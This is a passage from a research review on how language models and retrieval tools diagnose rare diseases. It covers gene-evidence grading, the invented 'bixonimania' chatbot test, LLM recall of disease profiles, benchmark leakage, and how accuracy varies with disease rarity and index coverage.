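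*Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death* applied this system to 21 genes that earlier papers had linked to Brugada syndrome, an inherited disorder of heart rhythm. Three teams independently reviewed the literature (130 publications, an average of seven per gene) and agreed that the evidence was definitive for *SCN5A* and limited for the other 20 genes. A panel of specialists accepted the scoring but reclassified all 20 as disputed, because they judged the evidence too weak to show that any of them causes the syndrome.

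This is strong evidence against treating a handful of papers as confirmation. The teams did not disagree about what the papers reported, so more accurate extraction would not have changed the result. The disputed genes have not been ruled out as causes, and later work could support some of them. In the meantime, a tool that reports one of them as an established cause could lead a laboratory to misinterpret a patient's test.

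A PubMed search for the gene will still find the original papers. ClinGen's curators can log a paper, give it zero points and publish their reasons, whereas a search index normally records only that the paper exists. Builders can add part of this missing information by attaching the current ClinGen grade to each gene–disease pair in the index. They need to be careful when combining grades from several groups. *TREAT*, a project to choose genes for newborn screening, used the highest available grade for each pair and then accepted only pairs rated strong or definitive. A tool that displayed only the highest grade would hide one group's "disputed" rating whenever another group had rated the same claim "limited" or better.

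### A made-up eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how AI chatbots respond when the only literature on a disease is false. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition with sore eyes and pink eyelids supposedly caused by screen use. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called it "relatively rare" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers responded to questions about eyelid colour that did not mention bixonimania.

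The preprints were easy to recognise as fakes. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described the symptoms of bixonimania, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time. A patient with a real ultra-rare disease may have a similar exchange. As the user rejects common explanations, the remaining candidates have fewer papers about them, so one bad source can have more influence on the answer.

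Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the chatbots treated the condition as more credible after a peer-reviewed article cited it. In March 2026 the journal *Cureus* retracted an article on dark skin around the eyes. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references in the article, including one to "a fictitious disease". It does not name the disease, but the article's subject matches her account. The article's authors disagreed with the decision.

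Neither magazine reports how many questions the team asked or how often each chatbot gave the false answer, so the experiment shows that the failure happened but not how common it was. The chatbots it tested were also from 2024. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result largely to training data taken from the web. But the first false answers appeared within a few months of the preprints, so live web search may explain some of them.

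Two false preprints would be a tiny part of the literature on a common disease, but no other papers on bixonimania existed to contradict them. Requiring at least two papers would not have stopped a tool from using them, and requiring a minimum number of patients might not have either. Osmanovic Thunström says the methods section described 50 people and stated that they did not exist. A program that extracted the number but missed the statement would put bixonimania in the audit's highest tier. Counting independent research groups would have been more useful, since both preprints had the same lead author.

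### What language models supply from memory

When a disease has few papers, a developer may want to have a language model fill the gaps in its profile. Groza and colleagues tested how much six models from 2024 and early 2025 could recall without searching. They asked each model for the main features and causal genes of every entry in Orphanet's list and compared the answers with curated profiles.

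For features, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. If a curated profile and a model's answer each have 15 features and share two, the index is 2/28, or 0.07. The median was below 0.10 for all six models. The index doesn't count near misses, such as a broader term for the right problem. On a measure that does count them, where 1 is a perfect match, the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.55 and the open models about 0.40.

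The models did better on genes, with a median recall of 0.64 for Claude, 0.61 for GPT-4o, and 0.35 to 0.50 for the open models. Every model also listed genes that the catalogues did not support. Groza and colleagues suggest that genes are easier to recall because they have fixed symbols, whereas authors describe the same feature in many ways, often in case reports behind paywalls.

Some of the extra features were correct. Groza and colleagues manually reviewed 130 of the 1,300 features that the commercial models had added in body systems where Orphanet listed nothing for the disease. Published case reports supported 42.3%, another 27.0% were already in OMIM, and 30.7% were invalid. The researchers chose this group because they expected it to contain the most invented features, so the error rate for all added features may be lower. The sample is small, so each percentage has a margin of error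 of about eight percentage points. A feature supported by a case report may also have appeared in only one patient, which could be a coincidence.

Nearly a third of these features are wrong, so adding them to a profile automatically would be unsafe, but they could be useful suggestions for a curator. Groza and colleagues propose prioritizing those that several models produce independently, but agreement between models has the same weakness as agreement between papers. Groza and colleagues acknowledge that many of the unsupported suggestions that models share are probably "correlated hallucinations", meaning that models with similar training data make the same mistake.

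### Why model-written profiles can still rank well

In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) report results that seem hard to reconcile with these. They had four models write profiles of 1,320 diseases and compared these profiles with NORD's expert-written reports by using each in a ranking system called GEN-KnowRD. The system ranks the diseases by combining a keyword search and an embedding search, then uses another model to reorder the top 20. In the initial ranking, Recall@1 was 69.0% with Claude Sonnet 4's profiles and 61.3% with the NORD reports. Reordering raised the NORD figure to 83.7% and reduced Claude's lead to 2.7% in relative terms, which puts Claude at about 86%.

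Both findings can hold because Groza and colleagues compared feature lists, whereas Yan and colleagues measured whether the right disease came first. The right disease may still come first when its profile has only four of 15 curated features, if those four are distinctive, and a wrong feature does little harm unless it changes the order of the candidates. Groza and colleagues saw this when they replaced LIRICAL's usual profiles with Claude's. LIRICAL then ranked diseases about as well as it did with Orphanet's annotations, though less well than with the HPO project's.

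The amount of text also affects retrieval. In the GEN-KnowRD study, Claude's profiles contained the most distinct medical concepts and the NORD reports were among those with the fewest, so a search had more chances to match Claude's profiles with a patient. That does not make them more accurate. Two clinicians rated the profiles of four diseases without knowing who or what had written them, and Claude's were in the middle on most criteria. Its profile of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, presented tests that are not clinically available as routine, and the NORD report on the same disease relied on outdated guidelines. Yan and colleagues found that the clinicians' ratings did not predict how well the profiles worked for ranking.

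The studies also covered different diseases, as Groza and colleagues used Orphanet's whole list, while Yan and colleagues included only diseases that already had a full report by NORD's experts. Three of the four models Yan and colleagues tested could search the web while writing. The fourth, DeepSeek R1, could not, yet its profiles also outperformed the NORD reports, which suggests that these diseases were already well represented in its training data.

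The high scores also need some caution. About 93% of the test patients came from published case reports, and Yan and colleagues did not remove references to the diagnosis from them. The reordering model also contributed information beyond the disease profiles. Given only the names of the candidate diseases, it still produced roughly equal scores across the different sources, although the full profiles worked better.

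None of this shows that a model can write a reliable profile of a disease with three published patients. Yan and colleagues state that further validation is needed for ultra-rare and newly described diseases. Given the same prompt, the model would have to write sections on symptoms, tests, treatment and prognosis, and it might fill them with information from better-known diseases. A curator can check such a profile line by line against the original reports. The Brugada teams spent an average of 14.5 hours on each gene, reading about seven papers, so three case reports should take much less time.

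## Whether accuracy falls with rarity or with thin literature

Once the builders have sorted their test diseases into tiers, they can score the tool on each tier to see where its accuracy drops, but the cause is harder to find. Diseases with few patients usually have few papers too, so a tool may fail because the disease is rare or because doctors have written little about it. The difference matters because builders can act only on the second cause, by adding papers to the index. Published studies disagree about which one predicts accuracy, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their patients and averaged their scores.

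### Accuracy by prevalence band

Jiang and colleagues found the steepest fall in accuracy. They took a random sample of 2,000 patients from the Phenopacket Store, a public collection in which curators have described 10,374 patients from the published literature using lists of HPO terms. Each language model received a patient's list and returned up to five diagnoses. The researchers looked up the prevalence of each patient's disease in Orphanet. Their "ultra-rare" group uses the same cut-off as this report, fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, and their "less-rare" group contains the more common rare diseases.

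| System | Recall@1, less-rare | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models (2024–2025) | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models (2024–2025) | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues' phenotype ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% |
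| Exomiser, ranking genes from features only | 21.2% | 13.3% |

Seven of the eight small models put the right disease first for 33–41% of patients with less rare diseases. The eighth, Yi-1.5-9B, did so for 7.2%. Within the ultra-rare group, accuracy kept falling as diseases became rarer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a 2025 model, got 45.8% right for diseases affecting 1–9 people in 100,000, 18.2% for those affecting 1–9 in a million, and 0.4% for anything rarer. The phenotype ranker, which gives more weight to unusual features, scored 34.0%, 26.7% and 25.2% on the same three bands.

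The large 2026 models improved mainly on the rarest diseases. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the best small model by nine percentage points on less-rare diseases and scored nearly five times as high as that model on ultra-rare ones. Its ultra-rare score is slightly inflated because it returned answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the patients without answers were harder cases. Neither this comparison nor the studies below include the leading closed models of late 2026, so the gap between ultra-rare and less-rare diseases may have narrowed further.

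Orphanet had no documented prevalence for 408 of the 780 diseases in the collection. Jiang and colleagues put these in a separate group, on which the language models did almost as badly as on the ultra-rare group. Counting these diseases as less-rare would have lowered the models' scores for the less-rare group to about 19% and hidden much of the drop in accuracy from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases. Anyone who sorts diseases by prevalence should treat a blank entry as unknown.

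The rule for marking an answer correct can also affect the result. Jiang and colleagues required the exact OMIM entry. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, used an earlier release of the same collection but a looser rule. They accepted "geleophysic dysplasia" for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2, because a list of features may not reveal the genetic form. Under that rule, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, ranked a correct disease first for 23.6% of 5,213 patients, and Exomiser did so for 35.5%. A strict rule may exaggerate the fall in accuracy with rarity, since dividing a disease into numbered forms makes each form rarer and harder to name. But it cannot fully explain the fall, because the phenotype ranker was scored under the same strict rule and its score fell much less.

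### Averaging over patients or over diseases

The scores in the table weight every patient equally, so diseases with many patients strongly affect the results. In the full collection, the less-rare group has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases. Of these patients, 405 have neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disease that causes skin spots and nerve tumours. Five diseases account for about 60% of the group. The ultra-rare group is much more even, with 4,780 patients spread over 291 diseases and no disease accounting for more than 9.7% of them.

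The alternative is to score each disease separately and then average the scores, so that neurofibromatosis type 1 counts no more than a disease with two patients. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the small models' score on less-rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%, while their scores on ultra-rare diseases stayed below 5%.

| Recall@1 | Less-rare | Ultra-rare | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
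| Small models, per patient | about 40% | 0.7–4.6% | 9- to 25-fold |
| Small models, per disease | about 10% | 1.3–4.9% | 2- to 6-fold |
| Phenotype ranker, per patient | 31.4% | 25.6% | 1.2-fold |
| Phenotype ranker, per disease | 12.7% | 23.3% | none; the score rises |

So the small models did well on neurofibromatosis type 1 and a few other diseases that appear in every textbook, but not on less-rare diseases in general. The ranker's fall in accuracy may not be real, even when measured per patient. After allowing for the tendency of patients with the same disease to have similar results, Jiang and colleagues could not rule out a fall of 14.5 percentage points or a rise of 14.6.

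The average over patients estimates how often the tool will be right for the next patient, if the test patients resemble those in the clinic. Most real patients also have one of a small number of diseases, but these may not be the ones curators have transcribed most often. The average over diseases shows how much of the catalogue the tool can handle, but it is noisy because a disease with one test patient can score only 0% or 100%. An evaluation should report both averages for each tier, with the number of patients and diseases behind each.

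### Two studies that found no fall with prevalence

*RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test built from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text papers. One task hides the confirmatory tests and asks for a diagnosis, using 49,760 cases of 4,597 diseases. The other provides the full information for 22,901 cases of 3,522 diseases. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best of the ten models tested. Its first diagnosis counted as correct (Recall@1) in 33.1% of cases on the first task and 64.2% on the second.

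According to Jiang and colleagues, the RareArena researchers also sorted their diseases by Orphanet prevalence and found that accuracy did not decline with rarity. They found that it did decline as PubMed mentions of a disease became fewer. Jiang and colleagues give no figures for either result, so we cannot tell from their account how strong the second trend is, but the first result directly contradicts the idea that prevalence drives accuracy.

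The choice of cases probably explains part of the disagreement. RareArena draws its patients from free-to-read case reports, and a disease that interests doctors can have many such reports even if it affects few people. In the Phenopacket Store, a single disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, can dominate the less-rare group. The mix of diseases also differs. GPT-4o did better on genetic diseases than on others in RareArena, so if the rarest bands contain more genetic diseases, that could offset a fall in accuracy with rarity.

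RareArena's models also had more information, because they read a written case description while Jiang and colleagues' models saw only a list of features. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a difference on their model, RaDaR. At one Beijing hospital, RaDaR listed the right disease among its first five for 66.9% of patients when it read the full record, but for only 35.1% when it saw just the extracted features. At two other hospitals the score fell from 72.6% to 28.6% and from 84.1% to 55.6%. A written record can include a test result that nearly identifies the disease, so a model could diagnose it correctly despite knowing little about it.

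RaDaR, which several RareArena researchers helped build, offers some indirect evidence about thin literature. Its developers tested it on at most three RareArena cases per disease, which greatly reduced the influence of diseases with many reports. On the task without confirmatory tests, RaDaR's top-five score was 42.5%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, scored 38.4%. GPT-4o had scored 56.9% on the uncapped set. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the lower scores are consistent with diseases with few reports being harder to diagnose.

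Chen and colleagues also found that RaDaR's lead over the second-best model grew from 1.1 percentage points on the most common rare diseases to 6.9 on the rarest. They had added 104,666 synthetic cases to RaDaR's training data, partly to make up for the shortage of real ones. The wider lead suggests that the extra training helped most with the rarest diseases, but it cannot show whether either model was less accurate on rarer diseases.

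The other negative result comes from a test of recall rather than diagnosis. Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a genetic disease's prevalence and how closely a model's list of its features matched Orphanet's. For example, models scored about as well on Leydig cell hypoplasia, an ultra-rare disorder of sexual development, as on tuberous sclerosis, which is much better known. They conclude that what models recall does not simply reflect how often a disease appears on the web.

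The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The exact overlap between the lists was already so low that it could not fall much further. The more forgiving measure gives credit for broad terms, so a model that lists "global developmental delay" for many diseases can score moderately well on all of them. Prevalence is also a poor proxy for how often a disease is mentioned on the web. Groza and colleagues' own results suggest that documentation matters, because the models did better on diseases profiled in both Orphanet and the HPO files than on those profiled only in Orphanet.

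### Prevalence, fame and base rates

The idea that models do badly on subjects with little written about them comes from research on general knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents covered it. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that accuracy also rose with the popularity of the person or thing in the question. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither was about rare diseases, but their findings make limited exposure during training a likely explanation for poor results on these diseases.

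Only a few companies can count how often a disease appears in a model's training data, so Jiang and colleagues used the number of patients with each disease in the Phenopacket Store as a substitute. When they compared less-rare and ultra-rare diseases with exactly the same number of patients, the per-disease gap in scores narrowed only from 15.9 to 15.1 percentage points. When they paired each less-rare disease with the ultra-rare disease closest to it in number of patients, the gap was 16.9 points. If how often a disease appears in training data explained the fall in accuracy, the scores in these comparisons should have been similar.

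This is weak evidence that fame is not the whole explanation. The second comparison had only 13 pairs, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 12 points. The number of patients in the collection is also a crude substitute for the amount of published literature, because two diseases can each have 20 patients there even though one has thousands of papers and the other has a single paper describing all 20. Jiang and colleagues say that their controls limit how much exposure could explain but do not isolate an effect of prevalence.

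Low prevalence could itself lower a tool's score. Suppose two diseases fit a patient equally well and one is 50 times as common. A tool that ranks the common one first will be right for 50 out of 51 such patients in an ordinary clinic. In a test with equal numbers of patients from each disease, the same tool will be wrong half the time, and every error will be on the rarer disease. Some of the drop in accuracy for rarer diseases may therefore occur because tests built from published cases penalise a sensible preference for common ones.

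Jiang and colleagues' ultra-rare group does not show what happens to accuracy when the literature is very thin. The group averages about 16 patients per disease, which would put a typical disease well above the 1–4 tier.

### Differences between benchmarks

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies and found an average Recall@1 of 43.3%. The results varied so widely that this average is a poor estimate of any one tool's accuracy. Scores depended heavily on the test set. Six results on RareBench, which brings together several sets of rare-disease patients, averaged 52.0%, while two results on the Phenopacket Store averaged 21.7%. Nguyen and colleagues counted 29.3% of RareBench's diseases as affecting fewer than one person in a million, compared with 52.8% of the Phenopacket Store's.

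The 30-point gap does not measure the effect of rarity alone, because the systems tested also differed. Two of the six RareBench results, 55.9% and 82.0%, came from systems that gave the model extra knowledge or had several models work together, while both Phenopacket Store results came from models working alone. The difference is smaller when only models working alone are compared, but the four on RareBench still scored between 32.3% and 55.0%, well above the 19.9% and 23.6% on the Phenopacket Store. Nguyen and colleagues could also find a prevalence class for only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases.

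Another comparison suggests that prevalence alone does not explain the scores. The MAC Medline test set has almost the same share of diseases with a prevalence below one in a million as RareBench (30.1%), yet models working alone scored 16–20% on it, compared with 32–46% on RareBench. MAC Medline has one published case for each of 301 diseases, whereas RareBench has several patients for many of its diseases. The lower scores on MAC Medline fit the pattern Jiang and colleagues found when they gave each disease equal weight.

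Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias, using a strict rule that a high rating in one of seven areas was enough. Even so, 18 of the 19 shared a serious problem, because their test cases might have been in the model's training data. No study followed new patients forward in time.

The review's clearest evidence on how exposure to a disease in training affects accuracy comes from MINT, a system Wang and colleagues built by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small 2024 model, on rare-disease cases. On outside patients, its Recall@1 was 47.6% for diseases in its training set and 7.0% for those that were not. A retrieval baseline reached 13.8% on the unseen diseases, so searching helped but still left most patients without a correct first answer. The unseen diseases may also have been rarer or harder to recognise, and results from such a small model are weak evidence of how large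 current ones would perform. Still, tests should hold out whole diseases as well as individual patients, because diagnosing another patient with a disease in the training set is easier than diagnosing a disease that was absent from it.

### When the test patient helped to write the profile

Phenotype rankers can also have leakage, matching a patient with his own case report as in the example of the two brothers. In Jiang and colleagues' ultra-rare group, 60.6% of patients came from a paper that the curators had also used for the disease's profile. The researchers tried two corrections. The mild one removes a feature from the profile if the patient's paper is the only source for it. The strict one removes every feature that the paper supports, even if other papers do too.

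| Ranker's Recall@1 | Less-rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.9% | 49.4% |
| Mild correction | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Strict correction | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Without a correction, the ranker would have appeared to do better on ultra-rare diseases than on less-rare ones. The true figure for ultra-rare diseases is probably between 5.2% (the strict correction) and 25.6% (the mild one). The mild correction leaves some leakage, because one curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and also contributed about 21,800 lines to the disease profiles. The strict correction goes too far by deleting genuine features of the disease just because the patient had them.

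To narrow the range, Jiang and colleagues ran the same ranker on 243 ultra-rare patients from three groups that had no part in building the Phenopacket Store. It ranked the right disease first for 23.0% of them, which suggests that the upper end of the range is more realistic. But the share varied widely between the groups (19.8% of 177 patients, none of 27 and 53.8% of 39), so a hospital could not use the 23.0% to predict how the ranker would do on its own patients.

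Leakage also makes it hard to say whether rankers beat language models on ultra-rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues selected 2,441 patients with ultra-rare diseases for whom none of the matching features in the disease profile came from the patient's own paper. The ranker's score fell to 9.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning scored 19.3%, close to its usual result. The profiles for these diseases listed about 40 features instead of 84, so the ranker may have scored lower partly because it had fewer features to match. The language model had an advantage that nobody could remove, since its training data probably included the patients' case reports.

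### Patients who do not match the published description

Low prevalence and thin literature are properties of a disease, but a tool can also fail because of the individual patient. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, studied this using ordinary hospital records instead of published cases. They searched the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases, and medical students confirmed that 145 of the patients had at least one. Software then extracted every feature it could find, about 128 per patient, and five open models had to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

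The best model, Llama 3.3 70B from late 2024, ranked the right disease first in 20.3% of 192 diagnoses and in the top ten in 40.1%. Patients whose disease made the top ten shared more features with Orphanet's profile of that disease than the other patients did with theirs. Most of the other patients still had at least one feature from their disease's profile, so the models usually had some relevant information but ranked other diseases higher.

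These results fit the case of the girl whose disease was well documented in older patients who did not resemble her, but they do not prove that the mismatch caused the failures. Eiz AlDin and colleagues counted shared features, and well-studied diseases tend to have longer profiles, with more features to share. The count may therefore partly reflect how much doctors have written about a disease. Many of the 128 features could also have come from other illnesses, because hospital notes record all of a patient's health problems.

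Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the patient's record while keeping the disease, and therefore its prevalence and literature, the same. They removed the most distinctive 30% of each patient's features, as if a doctor had not yet noticed them. On ultra-rare diseases, their ranker's accuracy fell from 25.6% to 16.6%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. A test built from carefully curated patients will therefore overestimate how well a tool performs at a first appointment. Test builders should record how well each patient matches the published description, along with the disease's tier.

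### A study that could separate the two

A better comparison would start with diseases whose prevalence does not match the amount of literature about them. Some very rare diseases, such as the genetic forms of obesity, have many papers, while others affect more people but are little studied. Researchers would sort diseases by both prevalence band and literature tier, then compare accuracy across bands within each tier and across tiers within each band. If accuracy depends on literature rather than rarity, it should change between tiers but stay about the same between bands.

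A matched-pair comparison would have to leave out diseases for which Orphanet has only a count of published cases or families. That leaves 745 of the 3,585 diseases in the 2019 data, which should still provide enough pairs. If results vary as much as they did in Jiang and colleagues' 13 matched pairs, detecting a gap of five percentage points would take about 70 pairs. Each disease should contribute the same number of test patients, so that no single disease dominates a group's results.

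Matching can never rule out every other difference between diseases, but the builders of a retrieval tool can also run an experiment. They could choose 100 diseases with at least 50 independent patients in the index and set aside further patients for testing, along with every paper that describes them. They would then run the test patients through copies of the index with 50, 10, 5, 1 and 0 patients for each disease. Because the diseases and test patients stay the same, any consistent change in accuracy must come from the index's contents.

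The language model would still have what it learned about these diseases in training, which could hide the effect of removing papers. Running it without search would show how well it does on that knowledge alone. The builders could also include diseases first described after the model's training ended, although these would start with far fewer than 50 patients and would need a separate comparison.

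The order in which researchers remove papers also matters. If they delete papers at random, the five patients left in the index may come from recent reports, which benefit from what doctors have learned since the disease was first described. Keeping the five earliest patients would better simulate a newly described disease, including the mistakes and gaps in its first descriptions.

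## What retrieval adds and where it fails

Removing papers from an index shows how much a tool depends on them, but a tool can also fail when the index contains the right paper. The search may miss the paper, or the language model may use it incorrectly or not at all. Developers should measure these failures separately because each needs a different fix.

### Three steps to an answer based on evidence

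A retrieval tool can base a correct answer on evidence only if the index holds that evidence, the search finds it, and the model uses it properly. The chance of all three is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures below are invented.

| Disease | In the index | Found | Used properly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 61% |
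| Sparse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 17% |
| Sparse, with a perfect search | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 34% |
| Sparse, with a perfect model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Sparse, with a fuller index | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 38% |

Builders can improve the search by adding disease synonyms, splitting papers into smaller passages or returning more passages. A stronger model or clearer instructions can improve how the tool uses what it finds. But even if both steps were perfect, the result for the sparse disease could not exceed 40%, and only adding evidence to the index can raise that limit. Sometimes the evidence exists but is missing from the index because of a licence or an old release. If nobody has published it, doctors have to describe more patients.

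The calculation leaves out correct answers that come from the model's parametric knowledge, so a tool's measured accuracy can be higher than the product.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows such a limit in a working system that builds a list of 30 candidate diseases and then has language models reorder it. The right disease was on the list for 69.7% of patients, and reordering could not change that. Reordering did raise Recall@1 from 22.7% to about 35%. But when the developers removed one weighting rule from the step that builds the list, Recall@1 reached 36.3% without any language model, so most of the apparent benefit of reasoning was available from a small fix to the search.

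### OGCaReBench

In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the OGCaReBench test to measure both the search and the model's use of evidence. Its 639 questions describe patients whose care fell outside standard guidelines, and most ask what the doctor should do next. One is about a woman with bleeding rectal varices whose other conditions rule out the usual procedures. Each question comes from a published case report, but the researchers had a language model change details such as the patient's age and add unrelated illnesses. Eight physicians then rated the questions, and the researchers kept only those that scored 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and physicians agreed with its grading in 93% of a sample of 100.

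The index held 53,617 open-access case reports. These scores use BGE-large, the best of the 15 search methods tested.

| Model | No search | One report retrieved | Five reports retrieved | Right report supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 56.0% | 76.8% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) | 51.2% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 46.6% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 86.5% |
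| MedGemma 27B (2025) | 37.1% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 78.7% |

Adding one retrieved report raised the scores of all nine models in the study by 20 to 26 percentage points. MedGemma with one report scored higher than GPT-5.2 without any. Adding more reports helped the large general models but could hurt smaller ones. The score of OpenBioLLM, a medical model that can process only about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, fell from 63.1% with one report to 47.6% with three.

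BGE-large ranked the right report first for 64.3% of questions and in the top five for 82.9%. When the researchers cut each report and question off after 512 tokens instead of splitting them into passages, it ranked the right report first for only 35.2%. MedCPT did worse than the keyword method BM25, even though it was trained on PubMed searches. It ranked the right report first for 20.8% of questions, compared with 56.0% for BM25.

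Every question's source report is in the index, so the first of the three probabilities is 100%. Multiplying the other two for GPT-5.2 (82.9% and 89.8%) gives 74%. The measured 82% is higher, presumably because GPT-5.2 answered some questions from knowledge learned in training or from similar reports. That score is a reasonable guide to accuracy on questions with a published precedent, but it does not measure accuracy on questions without one. The questions also cover unusual cases of all kinds, many in patients with common diseases, so the scores do not transfer directly to rare-disease diagnosis.

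### Errors with the right report supplied

GPT-5.2 still got 10.2% of the questions wrong when it had the source report. Lee and colleagues had another model sort the errors by type and checked some of the results by hand. For GPT-5.2, Gemini and the two Claude models, more than 40% of the errors came from doing a different task from the one asked, often by adding later steps. For example, the expected answer for a patient bleeding from an artery in the chest wall was an urgent angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, but the model also recommended a procedure to block the artery. A doctor might see little wrong with that answer, so the 10.2% probably includes some harmless differences from the expected answers.

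Other errors are more worrying. In one case, doctors had already examined a child's coronary artery with an ultrasound probe and next ordered a CT scan, but the model recommended repeating the ultrasound. In another, the model named the right drug for a patient with a brain infection but left out readmission to hospital and a repeat scan.

The marking also treats what one medical team did as the correct answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have more than one acceptable next step. A case report usually cannot show whether another treatment would have worked better, so a model may faithfully reproduce the report's decision without choosing the best care.

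### When the model already has the answer

Other studies have found much smaller gains from retrieval. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, a large comparison on biomedical questions, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of search method or document collection. They suggest that the main bottleneck is models' limited ability to use retrieved evidence. But retrieval would also add little if the models could already answer most of the questions from what they learned in training.

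Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested that explanation in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026), using a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. They gave access to PrimeKG, a public medical graph, to four OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, and asked them medical exam questions. No model's score changed by more than 3.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

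The researchers then built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases. Without it, the models answered 21–23% of four-choice questions correctly, about the same as guessing. With it, they answered 99–100% correctly. A third test combined 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones in one graph. The models answered all the textbook questions correctly without the graph, so it helped only with the invented facts.

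These results support the idea that retrieval helps most with facts missing from a model's training, but retrieval was easy in this test because the researchers wrote the questions from facts in the graph. A simple lookup program with no language model also scored 100%. In a related test, giving the model the source text worked as well as using a graph. Both researchers work for Samyama, which makes the graph software, although their negative result on public facts does not favour its product.

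Models can sometimes answer questions about new facts without retrieval. When asked which of several drugs approved in 2026 treats a given condition, the models were right about 84% of the time without the graph, even though most of the models predate the approvals. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru think the models inferred many answers from the drugs' names, since drugs of the same type often share an ending. The main exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, which the models got right only once in 12 attempts. Its name doesn't indicate its use. Many genetic syndromes are named after the doctors who described them, and those names are just as uninformative.

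The measured benefit of retrieval also depends on whether the model may use its own knowledge when it has no retrieved text. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a large benefit on Wikidata facts that were almost certainly in the models' training data. The study's instructions barred the models from using what they had learned in training, so they had little basis for an answer without the retrieved text. A comparison of a tool with and without search should let the model use its own knowledge when search is off.

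Very rare diseases probably fall between the two extremes that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested. A model may have seen the only case report on a disease during training and retained very little of it. They did not test this kind of partial knowledge. Their results also show that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with eight questions, the graph appeared to help the weakest model by 25 points and hurt the strongest by 12.5, but both effects disappeared with 200 questions.

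### How much index coverage retrieval needs

Searching an index that has little on a disease may be worse than letting the model answer alone. Elmofty and Leser (2026) compared the two approaches on several rare-disease benchmarks. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* that, on every benchmark in that comparison, each approach solved cases the other missed. Elmofty and Leser call a case "non-retrievable" if the search does not return the right disease as a candidate. They leave choosing between the two approaches for each patient to later work.

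The index coverage needed for search to improve average accuracy depends on how badly irrelevant documents mislead the model. Let *a* be the model's accuracy alone, *h* its accuracy with search when the index holds the right report, and *m* its accuracy with search when it does not. If *m* is lower than *a*, search improves average accuracy when index coverage exceeds (*a* − *m*) / (*h* − *m*).

OGCaReBench gives a rough estimate of *m*, the accuracy with a wrong report, for GPT-5.2. The model scored 76.8% when given one report retrieved by BGE-large. The report was the right one for 64.3% of questions, and if GPT-5.2 answered 89.8% of those correctly, they account for 57.7 of the 76.8 points. The other 19.1 points must then come from the 35.7% of questions with a wrong report, so it answered about 53% of those correctly. That is close to the 56% it scored without retrieval, so searching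 would improve its accuracy once index coverage passed about 11%. If wrong reports had lowered its accuracy to 40%, it would have scored only about 72% with search, and the threshold would be 50%.

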